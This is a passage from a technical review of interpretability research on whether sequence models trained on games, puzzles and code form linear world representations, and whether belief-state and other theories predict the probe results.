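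*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested CWM on programs that repeatedly permute five variables. The model did badly on the longest programs, mainly because it wrote a wrong line of code and then correctly followed it. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps. Each state is only one permutation from the previous one, so the model doesn't have to combine a long sequence of permutations at once.

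Tracking state becomes difficult again when traces reveal less. Rahmani cites evidence that transformers lose track of the state sooner when the trace shows it less often. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also considers programs in which part of the execution is hidden, so a model must track probabilities over several possible states.

Rahmani measured answers, not activations, so it is unknown whether traces make variables easier to read with a linear probe. They may help only at certain tokens. Just before a value appears in the trace, the linear output layer must be able to select it, so that value should be linearly decodable there. The model need not represent the other variables at that point, because their values are available at the tokens where they last appeared in the trace.

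### When tokens hide part of a string

CWM's mistakes were disproportionately on strings (text values). On a benchmark of short Python functions, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding traces that ran too long. Rahmani then nested simple functions inside one another and varied the type of data. With five nested functions, CWM was always right on numbers, lists and five other types, although there were only 10 tests of each. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five.

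Rahmani attributes this to the way a tokenizer merges characters. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own. But in the string `a-.-.b`, the tokenizer merges the middle characters differently:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` |
| `a-.-.b` | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` |

The separator's characters occur twice in the longer string, but never as the separator's own token. A model asked to split the string at the separator has to know which characters each token contains, because it can't find the separator by matching tokens. Printing the state doesn't remove this problem, because strings in the trace are written in the same tokens.

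The errors grow faster than independent mistakes would. CWM was right 95.3% of the time on the individual string functions, so if errors were independent, it would get all five steps right about 79% of the time. The observed rate was 25%, and rewriting the programs to show more intermediate values raised it only to 28%. Tokens that merge several characters could cause the extra errors, since each function may change how the whole string divides into tokens. But nesting can also produce longer and stranger strings, which might be harder to process in any notation. Training the same model on the same traces with one token per character would distinguish between the two explanations.

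## Does belief-state theory predict what was found?

Belief-state theory makes exact predictions when researchers know the source of the strings, as they do for most of the games and puzzles. But researchers did not derive predictions from the theory in the studies of Othello, chess, Sudoku, mazes and taxi routes. The predictions below for those worlds are inferences from the theory's definitions, not published results.

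### When nothing is hidden

In a board game with no hidden information, the moves determine the board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal belief state is then an indicator of that board. It has one coordinate for every possible board, where a board includes whose turn it is. The coordinate for the actual board is 1 and the rest are 0.

If a linear map could recover this whole vector from the activations, a linear probe could read any property of the board. "Black on D4" is the sum of the coordinates for all boards with a black disc on D4, and "mine on D4" is another such sum. The theory in its simplest form therefore predicts that linear probes for colour will work on Othello-GPT, but they don't.

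However, the full belief vector is far too large to fit in Othello-GPT's activations. Shai and colleagues suggested in their first paper that a model with the lowest possible loss needs as many dimensions as the source has states. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost perfectly with far fewer dimensions, so it must compress the belief vector.

The factored representation is the obvious candidate. A belief that is certain about the whole board is a product of certain beliefs about its parts, so a model loses nothing by tracking each part separately. The trouble is that more than one set of parts will do:

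| Parts stored separately | Dimensions | Linear probe for colour | Linear probe for mine or yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on each square, player to move | 129 | works | fails |
| Relative label on each square, player to move | 129 | fails | works |

Both codes are lossless and equally compact, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

Othello also differs from most of the sources on which Shai and colleagues later tested factoring, because whether a disc flips depends on the discs around it. In most of their sources, each part could update on its own once the token was known. A factored code still loses no information in Othello, since the moves determine the board exactly, but the experiments don't show that a model tends to learn such a code when the parts have to interact at every update.

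The permutation models of Li, Guo and Andreas are stronger evidence that the belief doesn't determine the format in which a model represents it. They all learned the same task in the same notation, and an ideal observer would always be certain of the current order. With three objects, the belief has six coordinates, one for each possible order, and parity is the sum of three of them. A linear map that recovered the belief would therefore also recover parity. But in the models that used the associative algorithm, linear probes found parity only in the last layer or not at all. Each probe used only one layer, so the belief could still be linear across several layers together, but in the models that used the other algorithm, the probes could recover parity from a single early layer.

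### What the future depends on

Predictive states give a sharper prediction because they group together all histories with the same future. In Othello, switching every disc's colour and the player to move leaves all future moves unchanged, so the two positions share a predictive state. An ideal predictor therefore needs to know whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, but doesn't need to track its colour separately.

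This explains less than it seems to. Every move adds one disc, so as long as nobody has skipped a turn, the number of discs shows whose turn it is, and the relative board then determines every colour. Two games can reach the same relative board with opposite colours only if one had an odd number of skipped turns and the other an even number. The model can therefore rarely discard colour while keeping the relative board, though it has no reason to store colour in a convenient form. The theory is compatible with the failure of linear colour probes, but it would have been equally compatible with their success.

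Skipped turns don't otherwise affect the argument. Li and colleagues' notation leaves them out, but an ideal predictor can tell from the board when a player has no legal move, so it remains certain of the position. It wouldn't even need to track whose turn it is, because it could swap "mine" and "yours" after each move and again after a skipped turn. Baldwin's probe nevertheless recovered whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy, and edits showed that the model uses this information. Predictive states are the minimum a model must retain, and a real model may retain more.

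When only one square is empty at the end of the game, all that remains to predict is whether anyone can play there, and most of the discs no longer matter. A strictly minimal predictor would stop representing those discs. Nanda and colleagues did find that probe accuracy drops late in the game, although mislabelled boards after skipped turns could also have caused this.

In mazes, models keep more information than belief-state theory requires. If a maze has no loops, only one path leads from the start to the target, so the predictive state at the path marker is that path. Walls elsewhere have no effect on the remaining tokens. Yet Ivanitskiy and colleagues' best probes recovered walls throughout the maze with more than 90% accuracy. The model probably keeps them because it can't work out the whole path in one pass and needs the maze again at later steps. Belief-state theory describes a predictor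 with unlimited computation, which would not need to keep those walls.

Chess differs from Othello because its tokens name fixed squares and its White and Black pawns move in opposite directions. Swapping the colours changes which strings can follow, even if the board is also flipped, so a chess model has to distinguish White's pieces from Black's. Karvonen and colleagues report, without giving figures, that linear colour probes fail in chess as well. If they do, it can't be because colour has no effect on which strings can follow.

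In Sudoku, the theory correctly identifies what a model can discard. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver needs only the locations of the empty cells and the digits present in each row, column and box. This fits the results of the cell probes, which never exceeded about 80%. Training scored only the tokens after the clues, so the argument applies from the end-of-clues marker onward, where the probes read.

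But the theory doesn't predict that the model will represent groups. In a solvable puzzle, a digit missing from a row must be a candidate for at least one empty cell in that row. A list of all candidates therefore contains the same information as a list of filled cells together with the digits in each group, and the model could have stored either. The angles between the probe directions suggest that it organises its candidates by group, which needs another explanation. One possibility is that this saves space, since the group features need only 189 dimensions.

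Backtracking makes the predictive state larger. During a guess, a predictor must be able to recover the earlier board, and after a failed guess it must keep track of which digits the solver has already tried. It could meet the first requirement by saving a copy of the earlier filled cells and groups, so it still wouldn't need the contents of individual cells. The second requirement explains why a failed digit must leave some trace, as in the example where a probe classified a withdrawn 5 as unavailable in its column until the model had made its next guess. The theory doesn't explain why that trace should lie along the direction for the column.

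### Renamed and split tokens

Renaming the tokens changes only the labels on the matrices $T^{(x)}$, so every belief stays the same. Models trained separately on the original and renamed tokens should therefore have the same belief geometry.

For a single model trained on both notations, the notation itself is an additional hidden variable. It is usually certain within a few moves, so a factored representation could use one board for both notations, plus one dimension to record the notation. A probe trained on one notation would then work on the other. The boards for Classic and Iago do have nearly the same shape, as the theory implies, but they lie along different directions, and the probes in *mOthello* didn't transfer between two languages without anchor tokens. The models apparently didn't learn the most compact factoring, perhaps because 512 dimensions leave enough room for two boards.

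Splitting a move into separate tokens adds predictive states partway through the move. After the `b` of `b 1`, a predictor must keep track of both the old board and the letter, since both affect what comes next. PGN chess notation adds another kind of state because it prints the move number. Two games that reach the same position at different move numbers have different futures in PGN, but can have the same future in UCI.

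The theory faces its hardest test where the next character is certain but later ones are not, such as at the space before a move number in PGN. It predicts that the model still represents the board there, possibly spread over several layers, as the beliefs were in RRXOR. Karvonen and colleagues found little linear information about the board at some characters. This is only weak evidence against the prediction unless a probe on all the layers together also fails.

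### Cities and code

Vafa and colleagues' compression test comes close to testing predictive states directly, because two taxi routes to the same intersection with the same destination have the same future. The model trained on random walks fails the test half the time, so it isn't an ideal predictor, even though a linear probe reads the taxi's position from it almost perfectly. For the models trained on shortest paths, this is a less fair test of the theory, because most random routes never occur among shortest paths and the theory doesn't define a belief after a string the source can't produce.

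Place names test the theory only weakly, because nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Almost any two cities differ in what text is likely to follow their names, so the theory requires a model to distinguish them, but it doesn't require latitude to lie along a direction. Karkada and colleagues start from how often words appear together and predict particular waves in the vectors. That prediction could more easily have turned out wrong.

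Ordinary code has the same problem. A defender of the theory can explain a successful probe by saying that the variable's value affects later lines, and a failed probe by saying that it doesn't. Settling this would require measuring how much the value changes the probabilities of later tokens.

In Jin and Rinard's Karel programs, the source is known and the robot's direction clearly affects which operations can finish the task, so an ideal predictor must track it. Yet linear probes identified the direction only about half the time, far less often than nonlinear probes did. The direction is therefore not linearly decodable, at least in activations averaged over the layers.

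### Poker and the linearity lemma

In poker, unlike the games above, players can't see the whole state. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five cards on the table, so anyone predicting the bets has to estimate what the opponents hold. Kamel and colleagues simulated more than two million six-player hands, wrote each as a string of cards and bets, and trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on them.

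A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. This is little evidence about beliefs, because the rank depends only on the player's own cards and the shared cards, which are both in the string. The gap between the probes could arise if the model adds one vector for the value of the first card and another for the second. With only kings and queens, two cards make a pair when they match, which is the same exclusive-or pattern as disc colour in Othello. A linear probe can't detect the pair from the summed vectors, but a nonlinear probe can compute it from the separate cards. Much of the 98% could therefore come from the probe's own computation, especially since the probes did best in the earliest layers and Kamel and colleagues give no comparison with an untrained network.

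Equity, the chance that a hand will win, does involve uncertainty. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, which corresponds to about 35% of the variation in those estimates. There is no linear probe result for comparison. Equity also only summarizes the belief and does not give the probabilities of particular opposing hands. If the simulations dealt opponents random cards, the estimates would also leave out what opponents' bets reveal about their hands.

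The training method is a further complication. Kamel and colleagues moved some tokens to the end of each string, left a marker in their place, and scored the model only on filling them in. The model wasn't trained to predict what follows an ordinary token, so the usual argument for finding a belief there doesn't apply directly. When the researchers hid a player's action, the kind of token the model had learned to fill in, linear and nonlinear probes both identified it about 80% of the time.

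Their paper also contains a proof that seems to explain why probes should be linear. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability of hidden state $s$ given the history $H_t$. For any future event $F$,

$$\Pr(F \mid H_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\, v_F(s),$$

where $v_F(s)$ is the probability of $F$ when the true state is $s$. The proof averages over the possible states and uses the fact that, once the state and the players' strategies are fixed, the history has no further effect on the future.

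The lemma is correct, but it only connects beliefs to predictions. To connect activations to beliefs, Kamel and colleagues assume that the residual stream contains a linear transformation of $b_t$. If it did, equity should be linearly decodable, because the chance of winning is one of the probabilities that the lemma covers. They tested equity only with a nonlinear probe.

Their own illustration shows how the assumption can fail. A model watches tosses of one of two coins and stores the log-odds $\eta$ that it is the first coin. Each toss adds a fixed amount to $\eta$, which suits a residual stream. Suppose the first coin lands heads 80% of the time, the second 20%, and both are equally likely at the start:

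| Heads in a row | Log-odds $\eta$ | Belief in first coin | Chance of heads next | Log-odds of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.33 |

The chance of heads is a linear function of the belief, as the lemma requires, but not of $\eta$. Kamel and colleagues have the output layer compute its scores as a linear function of $\eta$. Those scores would grow without limit, while the correct log-odds of heads cannot exceed 1.39, so the model would need a nonlinear step between $\eta$ and the scores. The columns after the first all contain the same information, but a probe that is linear in one is generally not linear in the others.

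### Two sets of rules in one model

*MetaOthello* provides a better test, because the uncertainty is real and the correct belief is easy to calculate. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on Classic Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, which has the same starting board and rule for legal moves but flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. If a move traps three discs, Classic flips all of them and NoMidFlip leaves the middle one alone. Many strings of moves are therefore legal in both games but lead to different boards.

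The players choose at random among the legal moves, and both games are equally common in training. After a string that is legal in both, the probability of game $g$ is

$$\Pr(g \mid \text{moves}) \propto \prod_k \frac{1}{n_k(g)},$$

where $n_k(g)$ is the number of legal moves in that game at step $k$. A move that was one of 8 options in Classic but one of 10 in NoMidFlip multiplies the odds of Classic by 1.25.

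A linear probe recovered this probability to within about 0.1 in layers five to eight. In the first four layers, it did no better than a probe that received only the moves and their positions. This agrees with belief-state theory, though the result has two readings. Chawla and colleagues trained the probe as a classifier with cross-entropy, so its weighted sum gives the log-odds of the game rather than the probability.

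The two possible boards also show why the choice of parts matters. If the model stored a separate probability for each square, it would lose the fact that all the conflicting squares depend on the same unknown, which game is being played. The moves determine both boards exactly, so a model could instead store the Classic board, the NoMidFlip board wherever it differs, and the probability of each game without losing information.

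Chawla and colleagues found something close to this. The model uses nearly the same directions for both boards, except on squares where the games often disagree. By the eighth layer, the probability that the games disagree on a square explained 95% of the variation in how far its directions differed. A separate signal for which game is being played then influences the choice of moves. On strings that were legal in both games, 48% of the probability the model assigned to moves legal in only one game went to Classic moves. Steering the components that produce the game signal raised this figure to 68% or lowered it to 1%.

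A second pair of games, Classic and DelFlank, tests what happens when one possibility becomes very unlikely. In DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs disappear. These rules allow so many more games than Classic's that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic after ten moves. On longer strings that are legal in both, the correct belief therefore puts almost no weight on DelFlank. Linear probes at the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The 67% may overstate how much information about the DelFlank board remains, because the two boards can have the same contents on many squares.

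This is the clearest agreement between the theory and a game-playing model. In a joint belief, each fact about the DelFlank board is weighted by the probability that the game is DelFlank, so its signal should shrink smoothly as that probability falls. From two pairs of games, Chawla and colleagues describe a more abrupt pattern, in which the model represents both boards when both games are plausible and otherwise represents only one from early on. Comparing the probe's signal strength with the calculated probability at each move would distinguish a gradual decline from a switch.

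### Other explanations of linearity

Belief-state theory doesn't explain by itself why a representation should be linear. Three other theories try to, each by a different route.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from the output layer. They assume that hidden concepts $c$ produce both the context $x$ and the next token, and prove that under certain conditions the vector entering the output layer is approximately

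$$f(x) \approx A\,\bigl[\log \Pr(c = c_i \mid x)\bigr]_i + b,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and the brackets contain one entry for each combination of concepts. The representation is thus linear in the logarithms of the beliefs, like $\eta$ in the coin example, and not in the beliefs themselves. The conditions are that context and next token together nearly determine the concepts, that the tokens' output vectors are diverse enough, and that switching from one token to another changes the likely concepts only slightly.

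Most of the worlds here don't meet these conditions. The diversity condition requires at least one more token than the model has dimensions. Othello-GPT would need 513 tokens, but its vocabulary has 60. The Sudoku model has enough tokens, but the rules of Sudoku give illegal placements a true probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite.

The theorem also applies only to the final vector, which under its assumptions is determined by the next-token probabilities. In RRXOR, many beliefs give the same odds for the next bit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a probe to distinguish them. Belief-state theory does give a reason, and the regression on all layers did distinguish them. In Sudoku, group presence remains readable after the last layer, even for groups that don't affect the next placement. If the model fit the next-token probabilities exactly, the final vector could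 not carry this information. In practice, training hardly penalises differences between very small probabilities, so the model can keep the information in those differences.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) partly attributes linearity to those near-zero probabilities. In its model, each token stands for a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female for "queen". A context that settles one concept rules out every token with the other value. To push the probabilities of those tokens towards zero, gradient descent keeps increasing the same differences between vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the task, that all the differences for a concept end up parallel. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences was at least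 0.97.

If the mechanism extends to Sudoku, it predicts linear features for groups, such as whether row 2 contains a 5. A 5 in row 2 rules out all nine tokens that would place a 5 in that row, and knowing its exact cell rules out no others in the row. Othello fits less well, because linear probes recover who owns each disc almost perfectly. Othello tokens name squares, so the mechanism would favour a direction for whether each move is legal. A disc's owner rules out a move only in combination with other discs, and the next token doesn't reveal the owner.

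Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the representation through training. They consider two yes-or-no concepts, for instance shape and colour, and measure whether the direction for shape is the same for red objects as for blue ones. Their score, $\alpha$, is the cosine similarity of the two directions. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the exclusive-or of the two concepts divided by the strength of shape, measured once in the inputs and once in the targets that the network learns to produce. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, training ends at

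$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_{\text{input}}\,\nu_{\text{target}}}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_{\text{input}}\,\nu_{\text{target}}}}.$$

In Othello, the two concepts are a disc's relative label ("mine" or "yours") and the player to move, and their exclusive-or is the disc's colour. The legal moves depend on the relative label but not on colour, so $\nu_{\text{target}}$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 1. The direction for "mine" should then be the same on both players' turns, even if the input mostly reflects colour. Belief-state theory lacks this inference. In chess, colour does affect the legal moves. If $\nu_{\text{input}}$ were 4 and $\nu_{\text{target}}$ were 0.01, $\alpha$ would be only 0.67, so relative directions should be less consistent than in Othello.

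A transformer differs greatly from this simple network, and Yang and colleagues find that nonlinear steps matter. With ReLU, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, while with erf, a smooth S-shaped function, it roughly follows the formula above. They also prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, either function never brings partly aligned directions closer together and generally moves them further apart. In the language model Gemma 4, they removed the nonlinear function from the MLP just before the activations they probed. Linear probes then generalised at least as well for 17 of 18 pairs of languages, though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

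The theories disagree most clearly about changes to the input that leave the predictions alone:

| Theory | What should be linear | Effect of adding redundant information to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Belief states | probabilities of hidden states, possibly across layers | none |
| Liu and colleagues | log-probabilities of concepts, in the final vector | none |
| Jiang and colleagues | concepts that rule out next tokens | none |
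| Yang and colleagues | concepts that stand out in the inputs or targets | possible, especially with ReLU |

Researchers could test this with Othello by putting a token for "black" or "white" before each move in the training games, without scoring the model on predicting it. The moves already determine the colours, so the tokens would add no information, and the model would still have the same moves to predict. The first three theories give no reason for the board's format to change. If Yang and colleagues' results for ReLU carry over to transformers, the directions for "mine" and "yours" should become less consistent between Black's turns and White's, and linear probes for colour might begin to work.
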